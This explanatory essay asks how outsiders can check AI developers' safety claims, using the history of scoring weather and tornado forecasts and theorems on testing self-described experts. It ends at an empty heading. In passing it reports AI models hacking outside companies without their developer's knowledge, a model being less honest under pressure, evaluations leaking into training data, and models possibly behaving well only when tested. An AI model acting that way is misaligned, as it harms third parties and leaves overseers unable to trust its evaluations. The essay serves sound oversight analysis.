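# Checking AI Safety Claims When Developers Keep Their Methods Secret: Lessons from Weather Forecasting

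## What AI developers claim about safety and what they keep private

A safety claim is a statement by an artificial intelligence (AI) developer that its system, one of the system's safeguards or one of the company's practices keeps a named risk below some level. The companies that build the most capable systems, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, now make such claims whenever they release a major model. Their main products are large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. The risks include a model helping someone make a biological weapon and a model breaking into other people's computers without being told to.

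Developers make most of their safety claims in three kinds of document. A system card is published with a new model and describes the developer's tests of that model, its risks and its safeguards. A risk report covers all of a company's models. Both are based on a safety framework, the policy in which a developer names the risks it tests for and says what it will do when a model reaches a set threshold. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. Both companies wrote these voluntarily, though California and the European Union now have their own rules. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is 186 pages. Even at this length, the documents leave out a good deal, and the developer decides most of what to omit.

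### Four kinds of claim

Some claims are about what a model can do. Anthropic writes of Mythos 5.1, "We have thus concluded that the model does not cross the CB-2 threshold." CB stands for chemical and biological, and a model crosses CB-2 if it can replace the few world-class specialists a team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic publishes a fair amount of the evidence. Specialists worked through attack scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insight that only a world-leading expert could offer). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists rated the model as equal to a knowledgeable expert, but a third gave it 0, so such ratings can vary widely between experts.

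The rule for turning the ratings into a verdict is harder to find. Anthropic publishes a numerical cutoff for a lower threshold, CB-1, which concerns help with known weapons for people with basic technical training. It counts a score above 0.80 on two long virology tasks as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. The CB-2 verdict depends on a judgement about the model's weaknesses, such as few novel ideas and poor strategic sense. In November 2026 Anthropic tested the next version, Mythos 5.2, in an exercise where teams had 16 hours to solve a hard scientific problem with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for another recent Claude model. The verdict stayed the same. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the verdict but asked what higher number would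 have changed it. Readers also cannot try the tests themselves. Anthropic describes the virology tasks in its card but does not include them.

Once a developer accepts that a model may have a dangerous ability, its safety claims depend on safeguards. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 abilities, and claims in the model's card that "these mitigations make catastrophic risk in this category low, but still not negligible". The mitigations include classifiers (separate programs that screen conversations as they happen), controls on who may bypass them, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and security against theft of the model. Decisions about who can use a model can depend on such claims. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives Fable's stronger safeguards as the reason Anthropic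 can offer that version to everyone.

Developers usually publish a list of their safeguards and a summary of attempts to defeat them. Anthropic reports that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra states that the model resists jailbreaks significantly better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and names the types of testing behind the claim. It gives no success rates for the attacks and refers readers to a longer system card. Developers keep most of the inner design of their safeguards private. Even a well-designed safeguard works only if someone switches it on. The Next Web's article *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse that no test of the filters themselves would have caught.

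Claims about a model's tendencies differ from claims about its abilities, since a model may be able to do harm without being inclined to. One of the numbered claims in Anthropic's August risk report is "Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely." Misalignment means, roughly, that something in the model's workings pushes it towards conduct that a fully informed, reasonable person would find unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. It is pervasive if it operates across a broad range of situations. Anthropic supports the claim with its experience of earlier models and of training processes designed to be adversarial, the details of how it trained the current models, and its tests of their behaviour. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz picked out the two arguments about training as especially hard for an outsider to evaluate. The evidence for them lies in the training methods,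 which Anthropic does not publish in full.

Developers normally publish rates and comparisons of how their models behave but keep the transcripts private. OpenAI reports that in a simulation using more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as its predecessor. The sample is large and the figure is useful, but because the tasks are internal, nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the comparison or examine the flagged behaviour.

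Raw records matter most after something has gone wrong. In August 2026 the office of Rep. Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, published a letter to Anthropic about three incidents in which the company's models had hacked outside companies without Anthropic's knowledge. Anthropic had disclosed some facts but had not released the logs. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office said Anthropic had still not provided the period, models and types of test behind the 141,006 test runs it had reviewed, the instructions the models had received, or the written reasoning they had produced. It also asked whether Anthropic could now affirm that there had been only three incidents. Unless outsiders know what the 141,006 runs covered, they cannot tell how reassuring it is that Anthropic found only three.

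Finally, a developer may claim that it followed its own policy. Anthropic introduced its February 2026 risk report as "part of our implementation of version 3 of our Responsible Scaling Policy". OpenAI has similarly written that its framework guided the company when its models approached the threshold for high biological capability in 2025. Parts of such a claim are easy to check. Readers can see whether a company has published a report that its policy requires, and Anthropic posts each version of its policy with a marked-up copy of the changes. But the policy changes often. Versions 3.2, 3.3 and 3.4 took effect on April 29, May 26 and July 8, 2026, and the August risk report has sections on revised thresholds for two risks, the automation of AI research and the development of novel weapons. A claim of compliance therefore means little unless readers know which version the company followed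 and what that version required.

A policy also calls for judgements, but the company makes those internally. In September Anthropic put the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. That explanation did not show how close the decision was. Readers learned this because Anthropic published a review of the August report's misalignment section that it had asked one of its Claude models to write. According to the review, as The Next Web reported, senior staff had disagreed over whether to raise the risk level, and the matter was "genuinely contested".

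### What stays private, and the developers' reasons

Training is the largest gap in what developers disclose. Anthropic describes the data behind Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic did not disclose the preceding pair's parameter count (the number of adjustable values in a model, a measure of its size), architecture, or training data and methods. Developers also keep some whole models private. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had built a model more capable than Mythos 5, and according to Mowshowitz the company intends it for internal use only. Outsiders can try out a released model, but with an internal one they don't know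 the method and see only the results the developer chooses to describe.

Developers give reasons for withholding this information, and some are good. In a report on the risk of sabotage by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic explained that it had removed text that "would directly increase misuse-related risk", as well as text that would reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree "not justified by any commensurate public benefit". The misuse argument is hard to dispute in biology. A full transcript of an expert coaxing a weapon design out of a model would help someone trying to build a weapon, and so would a precise account of what a classifier fails to catch. The commercial argument is a weaker ground for trust, even when it is sincere, because the company has to weigh its own interest against the public's, and nobody who has not seen the missing text can tell whether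 it did so fairly.

Tests also lose value when they leak. If a model's training data included the questions, a high score may reflect memory, and a model that has learned what a behavioural test looks like may behave well only when tested. Keeping tests in-house does not entirely prevent leaks. The Next Web reported that, according to the review by the Claude model, some of Anthropic's evaluations had leaked into training data and a mechanism meant to exclude such data had failed repeatedly. The review also criticised Anthropic for fully redacting one of the most informative incidents about the models' alignment when it could have published a more abstract version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair.

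In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent inspection of AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept that many details are legitimately confidential and that the criteria for judging a system need protection against gaming. But they also say that public information rarely includes the precise conditions of a test, whether its conclusions apply in other settings, or whether the company softened or withheld negative findings. They propose giving independent experts confidential access. Some of this already happens, on the developer's terms. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by the research organisation METR, drew on five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of its February report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's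 Risk Report*. Anthropic held a right of veto and redaction for that review but did not use it.

### The comparison with weather forecasting

Meteorologists have long dealt with people who ask for trust on similar terms. A secret-method forecaster issues or sells weather forecasts but will not explain how they are made. Some almanac publishers and private long-range forecasters have worked this way, for the obvious commercial reason that competitors can copy a published method. They tell sceptics to judge the forecasts by whether they come true. This sounds reasonable, since nobody needs to understand the method to do that. If a forecaster predicts a storm in a particular county on a particular day, the people who live there can see whether it happens.

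An AI developer that publishes its test results but keeps its training methods private is asking for similar trust to a forecaster with a secret method. In both cases, the natural check is the track record, which is the full list of past predictions or claims compared with what happened. The list needs to be complete because forecasters and developers may report selectively, publishing successes and leaving out failures or unfavourable tests. A forecaster who issues a hundred storm warnings, sees twenty come true and reprints only those twenty will appear never to miss. The base rate, which is how often an event happens regardless of any forecast, also matters. In a town where it rains one day in ten, a person who predicts a dry day every day will be right nine times in ten without knowing anything about the weather. Meteorologists have developed scoring methods that give no credit for this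 sort of success.

Both problems carry over to AI. Developers do publish some unflattering results. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than the company's recent models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that, in tests without the extra safeguards used in production, the model refused malicious requests for help with hacking and similar work less often than any other model in the comparison. These disclosures are good evidence against the crudest kind of selective reporting, but they don't show how many other bad results there were. Mowshowitz found the August risk report moderately reassuring, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". The base rate is a problem because no AI model has yet caused a catastrophe on the scale that these reports address. A developer that had declared all its models safe from causing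 one would so far have been right every time, whether its methods were careful or careless.

The comparison with weather forecasting is weakest on how long claims take to check. Forecasters can check a daily forecast the next day and a winter forecast within months, so a daily forecaster collects hundreds of settled predictions in a year. A claim that a catastrophe is unlikely may never be settled. A year without one is expected whether the risk is low or very low, and even a catastrophe would not strictly refute the claim, since unlikely things sometimes happen. Narrower safety claims can fail quickly. For example, the claim that nobody has found a critical jailbreak becomes false as soon as somebody finds one. But models also change faster than evidence about them builds up. Anthropic released new models on September 1, September 22 and November 9, 2026, and a lack of problems with one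 model is only indirect evidence about the next.

AI developers also differ from weather forecasters in who holds the evidence. Anyone can check a forecast against the public weather record, even if the forecaster's method is secret. But the company whose safety claim is in doubt often holds the logs that would show how its AI model behaved, so it can keep both its method and its results secret. Anyone deciding whether to believe a safety claim therefore has to ask when results are enough and when someone must see the method.

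## How a record of predictions is scored

The share of a forecaster's predictions that came true is an obvious score, but it can be very high and reveal almost nothing about the forecaster's ability. This happened in 1884, when John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, scored his experimental tornado forecasts this way. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) traces in detail the dispute that followed, which produced scores that meteorologists still use.

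Finley divided the central and eastern United States into 18 districts. From March to May 1884 he used the morning and afternoon weather maps to state whether conditions in each district were favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes, usually over the next eight hours. He treated "favourable" as a forecast of a tornado, which came true if at least one funnel-shaped cloud appeared in the district during that period. These were his results for the three months:

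| | Tornado occurred | No tornado occurred | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 (hits) | 72 (false alarms) | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 (misses) | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley measured accuracy, the share of all forecasts that were correct, and scored 96.6% ((28 + 2,680) / 2,803). Two months after Finley published, Grove Karl Gilbert, a geologist at the US Geological Survey, pointed out that a person who forecast "no tornado" every time would have been right on 2,752 of the 2,803 occasions, or 98.2%. That is a higher score than Finley's, and it requires no knowledge of the weather. Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, quote a letter to *Science* from the same summer: "An ignoramus in tornado studies can predict no tornadoes for a whole season" and still be right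 about 95% of the time.

Tornadoes were rare, so 2,680 of Finley's 2,708 correct forecasts were forecasts of no tornado. Gilbert objected to giving these the same credit as a correct forecast of a tornado. But he also wrote that the work showed encouraging progress, in a passage reproduced by Halbert (2021) in *Library Series*.

### Gilbert's score and Peirce's score

Gilbert's remedy was to leave the correct forecasts of quiet weather out of the count. He divided the hits by the number of occasions on which Finley forecast a tornado, or a tornado occurred, or both:

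28 / (28 + 72 + 23) = 28/123 ≈ 0.23

A forecaster who never predicts a tornado has no hits and scores 0 on the measure that meteorologists now call the critical success index or the threat score.

Gilbert saw that some of the hits could be luck, so he also worked out a corrected score. Tornadoes occurred on 51 of 2,803 occasions, so someone who made 100 tornado forecasts at random could expect about 100 × 51 / 2,803 ≈ 1.8 hits. Subtracting 1.8 from both the top and the bottom of the fraction lowers Finley's score slightly, to 0.216. His 28 hits were still about 15 times the number expected by chance.

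In November 1884 the logician and philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce proposed a different score in *The numerical measure of the success of predictions*. It is the hit rate (the share of tornadoes that the forecaster predicted) minus the false alarm rate (the share of quiet occasions on which the forecaster predicted a tornado):

28/51 − 72/2,752 ≈ 0.549 − 0.026 ≈ 0.52

Peirce derived this score by imagining that an infallible forecaster makes a fraction *i* of the predictions and someone guessing at random makes the rest. If the guesser says "tornado" a fraction *g* of the time, the hit rate is *i* + (1 − *i*)*g* and the false alarm rate is (1 − *i*)*g*. Subtracting the false alarm rate from the hit rate leaves *i*. On this reading, Finley's record looks like that of someone who knew the future 52% of the time and guessed otherwise. Someone who always forecasts "no tornado" again scores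 0.

The two scores differ so much because they treat the 72 false alarms differently. Gilbert compared the false alarms with the hits, which they outnumber by more than two to one. Peirce compared them with the 2,752 occasions without a tornado, of which they make up only 2.6%. Both comparisons are legitimate. Someone who has just heard a tornado forecast wants to know how often such forecasts come true, and Finley's did 28% of the time. Judging how often tornadoes arrive without warning requires the hit rate, and Finley missed 45% of the tornadoes.

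Gilbert's score also depends on how common the event is. Suppose a forecaster had Finley's hit rate and false alarm rate in a region where tornadoes were ten times as frequent. The forecaster would have 280 hits, 60 false alarms and 230 misses. Gilbert's score would rise from 0.23 to 0.49, although the forecaster would be no better at telling dangerous conditions from safe ones. Peirce's score would stay at 0.52. *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026) adopts Peirce's score as its main yes-or-no measure partly for this reason. *TCBench* (2026), a benchmark for tropical cyclone forecasts, uses both scores for storms that strengthen rapidly.

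The philosophers Ebert and Milne argue that Peirce's score is the only existing one suited to rare and severe events, partly because it penalises a miss more heavily than a false alarm when the event is rare. They compare two forecasters who each have 5 hits and 500 correct forecasts of no event. The first has 5 false alarms and 1 miss, and the second has 1 false alarm and 5 misses. Both are 98.8% accurate and have the same Gilbert score. Peirce's score is 0.82 for the first and 0.50 for the second, which is the right order if a miss can kill people and a false alarm mostly wastes their time.

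But Peirce's score can reward a forecaster for issuing too many warnings. If Finley had issued 515 more tornado forecasts, catching 15 more tornadoes and raising 500 more false alarms, his Peirce score would have risen from 0.52 to about 0.64, even though 93% of his tornado forecasts would have been wrong. Gilbert's score would have fallen to 0.07. *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research*, a guide hosted by the World Meteorological Organization, warns that Peirce's score gives too much weight to the hit rate for rare events, and suggests that it may be more useful for frequent ones. The choice of score depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and a forecaster who can make that choice after the forecasts are checked can select the score that makes the record look best.

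Another early critic, the German meteorologist Wladimir Köppen, doubted that any single number could express the worth of a set of forecasts. He preferred to compare what happened after opposite forecasts. Tornadoes followed 28% of Finley's forecasts of a tornado and 0.9% of his forecasts of none, a gap wide enough to show that the forecasts carried information. Köppen also looked at two sets of temperature forecasts for Hamburg in the summer of 1883. Cold weather followed 50% of the month-ahead forecasts of warmth and 54% of the month-ahead forecasts of cold, so those forecasts were close to worthless. For the daily forecasts, the figures were 8% and 95%, so Köppen could tell which set was better without knowing how either was made.

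### Skill against climatology

Beating random guesses is easy, because people already know something about their local weather. Meteorologists therefore measure skill, which means accuracy beyond that of a reference forecast. The reference is often climatology, a forecast that repeats the long-term average for the date and place. It can also be persistence, a forecast that current conditions will continue, which the American Meteorological Society uses in *Weather Analysis and Forecasting* (2015).

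Suppose temperature forecasts for a town are wrong by 3 degrees on average, and using the normal temperature for the date as the forecast would be wrong by 6 degrees on average. The forecaster has removed half of the error, so the skill is 1 − 3/6, or 50%. If the forecaster's average error were 7 degrees, the skill would be 1 − 7/6, or about −17%, and people would do better to look up the normal temperature. According to Penn State's *Assessing Forecast Accuracy*, forecasts of temperature on a specific day often lose all their skill by nine or ten days ahead, yet some apps still predict daily highs and lows for weeks beyond that.

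Finley's record looks less impressive against a reference of this kind. He had 28 hits, 15 times as many as random forecasts would have had, but a person who knew only which districts and months had the most tornadoes would also have beaten random forecasts. Halbert suspects that Finley did no better than climatology but lacks the figures to test this. Finley's table is not enough to test it, because it pools all the districts and months.

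### Scoring probabilities

Finley's forecasts were yes or no, but most forecasters are unsure and can say how unsure they are. A 70% chance of rain is neither right nor wrong on any one day, so it needs another kind of score. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed the one that became standard. In its usual modern form, the scorer writes 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtracts the forecast probability, squares the difference and averages the results over all the forecasts. A forecast of 70% scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it stays dry. Lower scores are better, and they range from 0 for a perfect forecaster to 1 for one who is always certain and always wrong.

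Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, gave an example with ten real forecasts. It rained on three of the ten occasions. His original formula counted both rain and no rain, so it gives scores twice as large as the modern one. On the modern scale, the forecasts scored 0.095. A forecaster who said 20% every time, Brier's example of a climatological forecast, would have scored 0.22. The skill was therefore 1 − 0.095/0.22, or about 57%. Even a forecaster who knew in advance that it would rain three times in ten, and said 30% every time, would have scored 0.21.

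Calibration is a separate property. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. In a worked example by the forecasting researcher Stephan Kolassa, a forecaster gives a probability of 75% on 12 occasions and the event happens on 9 of them, which matches the forecast exactly. The same forecaster gives a probability of 0% on 8 occasions, but the event happens on 2 of them, so the forecaster has a calibration problem despite the accurate 75% forecasts.

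Good calibration does not prove that a forecaster knows much. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every day will be perfectly calibrated but never distinguish wet days from dry ones. *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) notes that calibration does not prove honesty either. A forecaster who could see a storm coming but still said 30% would keep a calibrated record while hiding useful information. The Brier score penalises withholding information in this way, because it rewards forecasters both for calibration and for moving their probabilities towards 0% or 100% when they have good reason to.

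Brier's main concern was that a bad scoring rule changes what forecasters say. He described forecasters "playing the system" by working out which forecast would score best instead of what the weather would be. A proper scoring rule removes this temptation. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines it as a rule under which forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they actually believe. The rule is strictly proper if every other statement has a worse expected score.

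The Brier score is strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster minimizes her expected penalty only by reporting what she believes. Suppose she believes that the chance of rain is 70%. If she says 70%, her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she says 100%, the penalty is 0 when it rains and 1 when it doesn't, so her expected penalty is 0.30. If she says 50%, the penalty is 0.25 either way. In general, a forecaster who believes *p* and says *q* has an expected penalty of *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The first term reflects her real uncertainty, and she cannot change it by reporting a different number. The second term is the added penalty for misstating her belief, and it is zero only when *q* equals *p*.

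A rule that scores the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, rather than its square, fails this test. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying so, but only 0.30 for claiming certainty. The statistician Robert Winkler pointed out in 1994 that even the percentage improvement over climatology is not strictly a proper score. Proper scoring also encourages honesty only in forecasters who care about their score. A company that sells more by sounding confident may accept a somewhat worse score.

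### A filter that is 99% accurate

Finley's mistake is easy to repeat with AI safeguards. In an invented example, a developer says that its filter for dangerous requests is "99% accurate". One request in 10,000 is dangerous, so a million requests contain 100 dangerous ones and 999,900 harmless ones.

The natural reading is that the filter correctly classifies 99% of dangerous requests and 99% of harmless ones. It then blocks 99 of the 100 dangerous requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so only about 1 in 102 of the 10,098 blocked requests is dangerous. The filter scores 0.98 on Peirce's measure and 0.01 on Gilbert's, a wider gap than for Finley's forecasts.

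But "99% accurate" could also describe a filter that is useless:

| Invented filter, per million requests | Dangerous requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right about 99% of each kind | 1 | 9,999 | 99% |
| Catches nothing dangerous | 100 | 9,900 | 99% |
| Blocks nothing at all | 100 | 0 | 99.99% |

The last filter is like a forecaster who never predicts a tornado, and it has the best accuracy of the three. To choose among them, a reader needs to know the share of dangerous requests that each filter catches, the share of harmless requests that it blocks, and the base rate. The reader also has to decide how bad each kind of error is. Wrongly blocking ten thousand questions might be justified to stop 99 attempts to build a weapon, but not to stop 99 rude jokes.

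Scoring a filter is also harder than scoring Finley's forecasts because people can reword a blocked request and try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A filter's score on single requests can therefore make it look much safer than it would be against a determined person.

### What a score needs

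All of these scores require the forecaster to fix the prediction and its wording before the outcome is known. Otherwise, a forecaster can make "unsettled weather" fit almost any outcome by explaining later what it meant. In 1889 another critic, Clayton, accepted that scorers must allow forecasts some latitude, but wanted scorers to state the amount in advance so that personal bias could not affect the result.

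The event also needs a definition that a stranger could apply. In *Verification of Tornado Predictions*, Hazen scored Finley's forecasts for June 1885 in two ways. Gilbert's first measure gave 15%. Hazen thought it unfair that a tornado five miles outside the predicted district counted as both a false alarm and a miss, so he gave partial credit for near misses and counted other destructive storms at a lower weight. This raised the score to 49%. His complaint was reasonable, but he worked out the weights after studying the storms, which gave him a lot of freedom. A claim that nobody has found a "critical" weakness in an AI system leaves similar freedom to whoever decides what is critical.

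The list of predictions also has to be complete. Finley's critics could correct him only because he had published his false alarms and misses along with his hits. His record of actual tornadoes was weaker. He admitted that his more than 800 reporting stations were too few to cover the districts, so some of his 72 false alarms may have been tornadoes that nobody reported. Modern records also have gaps. Glahn (2005) points out that nobody knows how many times US forecasters correctly decided against issuing a tornado warning. Gilbert's first score can be calculated without that number, but Peirce's can't. For an AI filter, the missing number is likely to be more worrying, because it is the number of dangerous requests that the filter let through. The developer can estimate it only by checking a sample of the requests that the filter did not block.

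A score needs a reference forecast that is hard enough to beat. Hazen noted that some districts had thirty or more tornadoes a year while others had only one, so a single average for all of them is a poor guide to any. For an AI safeguard, the reference might be an older filter or no filter at all, tested on the same requests. A useful reference is much harder to find for an event that has never happened, such as an AI catastrophe. Even under the Brier score, a forecaster who said 0% every year has so far scored better than one who honestly said 1%.

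## What a track record can and cannot prove in theory

A forecaster may make clearly worded predictions, keep a complete record and be well calibrated, yet know nothing about the weather. Economists and statisticians have proved theorems about this possibility since the late 1990s. Their papers usually feature a tester, Alice, and a self-described expert, Bob, who announces a probability of rain each day. Bob may know the true chances or be bluffing. Alice wants a test that a real expert would pass and a bluffer would fail.

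### How to look calibrated without knowing anything

Some tests are very easy to fool. Suppose Alice checks only whether Bob's average forecast is close to the share of days on which it rained. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, give a way to pass this test without knowing any meteorology. Bob keeps a running total of his forecasts and a running count of rainy days. He forecasts 50% if the two are equal, 100% if the total is below the count, and 0% if the total is above it.

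| Day | Bob's forecast | Weather | Total of forecasts | Rainy days so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Rain | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 100% | Dry | 1.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0% | Dry | 1.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 0% | Rain | 1.5 | 2 |
| 5 | 100% | Rain | 2.5 | 3 |
| 6 | 100% | Dry | 3.5 | 3 |

Whatever the weather, the sum of Bob's forecasts and the number of rainy days stay half a day apart. After 100 days, his average forecast will be within half a percentage point of the true frequency of rain, even though he is often certain and wrong.

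A calibration test would catch this bluff because it checks the days with each forecast separately, and it rained on only one of the three days when Bob said 100%. No fixed forecasting rule can guarantee calibration. In an example that Vyugin (2008) generalises, it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%, so it rains after every forecast of 40% and never after a forecast of 60%.

In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) proved that Bob can get round this by choosing his forecasts partly at random. Suppose he tosses a coin each morning and forecasts a 49% chance of rain if it lands heads and 51% if it lands tails. The weather may depend on everything he has done so far, but it cannot depend on how today's coin will land, so it will rain on about the same share of his 49% days as of his 51% days. If that share is about half, both forecasts look accurate. If it is higher, Bob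 can see this in his record and start mixing higher numbers. Foster and Vohra proved that some rule for choosing the mix works against every possible sequence of weather.

*Calibration*, a later review by Foster and Vohra (2011), includes a short proof that treats forecasting as a game between Bob and an opponent called Nature, who picks the weather. If Nature had to announce its plan, including the odds of any dice it would roll, Bob could work out the chance of rain each day, round it to the nearest percentage point and be well calibrated in the long run. He therefore has a good reply to every plan. By the minimax theorem, a standard result about such games, he must also have a single randomised plan that does about as well when Nature announces nothing.

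Guaranteeing good calibration can take a long time. Hart (2022) shows that *N*³ days are enough to guarantee a calibration error of at most 1/*N*, which means 1,000 days for an error of 10 percentage points and 8,000 days, or about 22 years, for 5 points. But these figures allow for the worst possible weather for the forecaster. In a town where it reliably rains on 30% of days, Bob can be well calibrated by forecasting 30% every day.

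### Harder tests

Alice can add more checks. Suppose two dry days always alternate with two wet days, and Bob says 50% every day. He is calibrated overall, and also on odd days and even days taken separately. But a check on the days that follow two dry days would expose him, because it always rains then. Foster and Vohra's review, however, describes a theorem showing that for any list of such checks, even an infinite one that Alice could number one by one, Bob has a randomised plan that will eventually satisfy them all.

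*The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) extended the result from calibration to any test that ends after a fixed number of days and uses only the forecasts and the weather. If an expert who announces the true chances would pass such a test with a probability of at least 95%, whatever those chances are, then a bluffer who knows the test can randomise their forecasts so that they also pass with a probability of at least 95% on every sequence of weather. The same is true of any other percentage.

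Olszewski and Sandroni removed the time limit. In their version, Alice can collect data forever and reject Bob on any day, but she can judge him only by the forecasts he has actually made. Bob can still come as close as he likes to an expert's chance of passing. Making him forecast a fixed number of days ahead does not help Alice, and neither does raising the stakes. If every real expert would sign a contract with a small fee and a severe penalty for rejection, a bluffer would sign it too. Shmaya later extended the result to essentially every test that mathematicians can define in these terms.

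Proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score, reward knowledge as well as calibration, but they work better for comparing forecasters than for judging one alone. Foster and Hart (2023) compare two calibrated forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One forecasts 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days and scores 0, which is perfect. The other always forecasts 50% and scores 0.25. If Alice sees only the second forecaster, she can't tell from his score whether to believe him, because 0.25 is the best possible score if rain is like a coin toss and a poor one if it follows a pattern. She would have to know already how predictable the weather is, which is what she was hoping to learn from Bob.

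She could require Bob to beat climatology. Most bluffers would fail, but so would a real expert in a place where climatology is the best anyone can do. The theorems don't apply to such a test, because they cover only tests that someone who reports the true chances will nearly always pass. In weather forecasting, failing such an expert does little harm, because nobody needs to buy forecasts from an expert who cannot improve on the long-term average, however honest the expert is.

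### Asking for the whole theory in advance

The bluffer's advantage also depends on Alice seeing only the forecasts Bob makes each day. She could instead ask him, before the first day, for a complete theory that gives the chance of rain on every future day after every possible run of earlier weather. Most of those forecasts would be about situations that never arise, but *Non-Bayesian Testing of a Stochastic Prediction* (Dekel and Feinberg, 2005) proves that having them makes a stronger test possible. The test always passes the true theory, and a bluffer cannot be sure of passing it, however he randomises.

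The test assigns each theory a set of weather sequences. If the theory is true, the weather is certain to fall within its set, but most rival theories (in a technical sense of "most") give that set a probability of zero. If Bob's theory is that rain has an independent 30% chance every day, the set could contain the sequences in which the share of rainy days settles at 30%. Bob fails if the weather falls outside his theory's set. For every bluffing plan, there are infinitely many weather sequences on which the bluffer is certain to fail.

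Nobody could use this test as it stands, because it can never pass anyone in a finite time. A modified version can reject a theory in a finite time, but Foster and Vohra warn in their review that the wait may be extremely long. The original proof also relied on the continuum hypothesis, an assumption about the sizes of infinite sets that the usual axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute. *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) avoids that assumption. Dekel and Feinberg say that their approach does not suit a forecaster who "feels in their bones" what tomorrow's weather will be, because that person has no theory to hand over.

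In principle, then, disclosing a method makes a stronger test possible. The forecaster would only have to commit to what the method would forecast in every situation, not explain how it works. Someone with a secret program could leave a sealed copy with a trusted third party, who could run it on invented weather. But a full explanation allows a much quicker check that doesn't depend on these theorems. Anyone who read Bob's coin-tossing plan would know he was bluffing, because it uses only his own past forecasts and the past weather.

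For an AI safety claim, the forecasts that were never made correspond to the verdicts a developer would have given if its tests had come out differently. Mowshowitz wanted one of these hypothetical verdicts for Anthropic's CB-2 decision on chemical and biological weapons. A developer that sets out before testing which results would lead to which verdict gives outsiders more to check than one that publishes only its verdict, even if it keeps the rest of its method private.

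*Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2012) proposes a less demanding test, in which the expert must say when he will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies. Real experts can pass this test without bluffers being able to cheat it, but it works only if Alice can rule out in advance all theories that nobody could learn from data.

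### Comparing two forecasters

The problem becomes much easier if there are two experts and one knows the true chances. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) proves that a simple test can then identify the informed one. The test reaches any chosen level of confidence within a fixed time. It uses only the forecasts the experts actually make, and Alice does not need to know anything about the weather beforehand.

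We can compare experts by how probable their forecasts made the actual weather. Suppose one expert gives an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days, another gives 50%, and it rains on eight of the ten. The first expert gave this sequence a probability of 0.8⁸ × 0.2² ≈ 0.0067, and the second gave it 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001. The ratio is about 7 to 1 in favour of the first. Over 50 days of the same pattern, the ratio would be about 15,000 to 1.

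The test depends on one expert being informed. According to Foster and Vohra's review, if nobody knows the truth, bluffers can again pass, even without coordinating. Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, instead compare experts separately for each combination of forecasts. On days when one expert says 70% and another says 30%, for example, at most one of them can be calibrated. They showed that a version of this test prevents several bluffers from all passing at once, even when no real expert is present, but it also fails some real experts.

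Forecasters who keep their methods secret usually compete with the national weather service, which explains its methods and forecasts the same weather. AI developers rarely have such a rival. An outside group could try to predict how often a new model will fail a particular test, then compare its prediction with the developer's. But the developer would have to announce the test and its own prediction before running the test.

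### Which assumptions hold in practice

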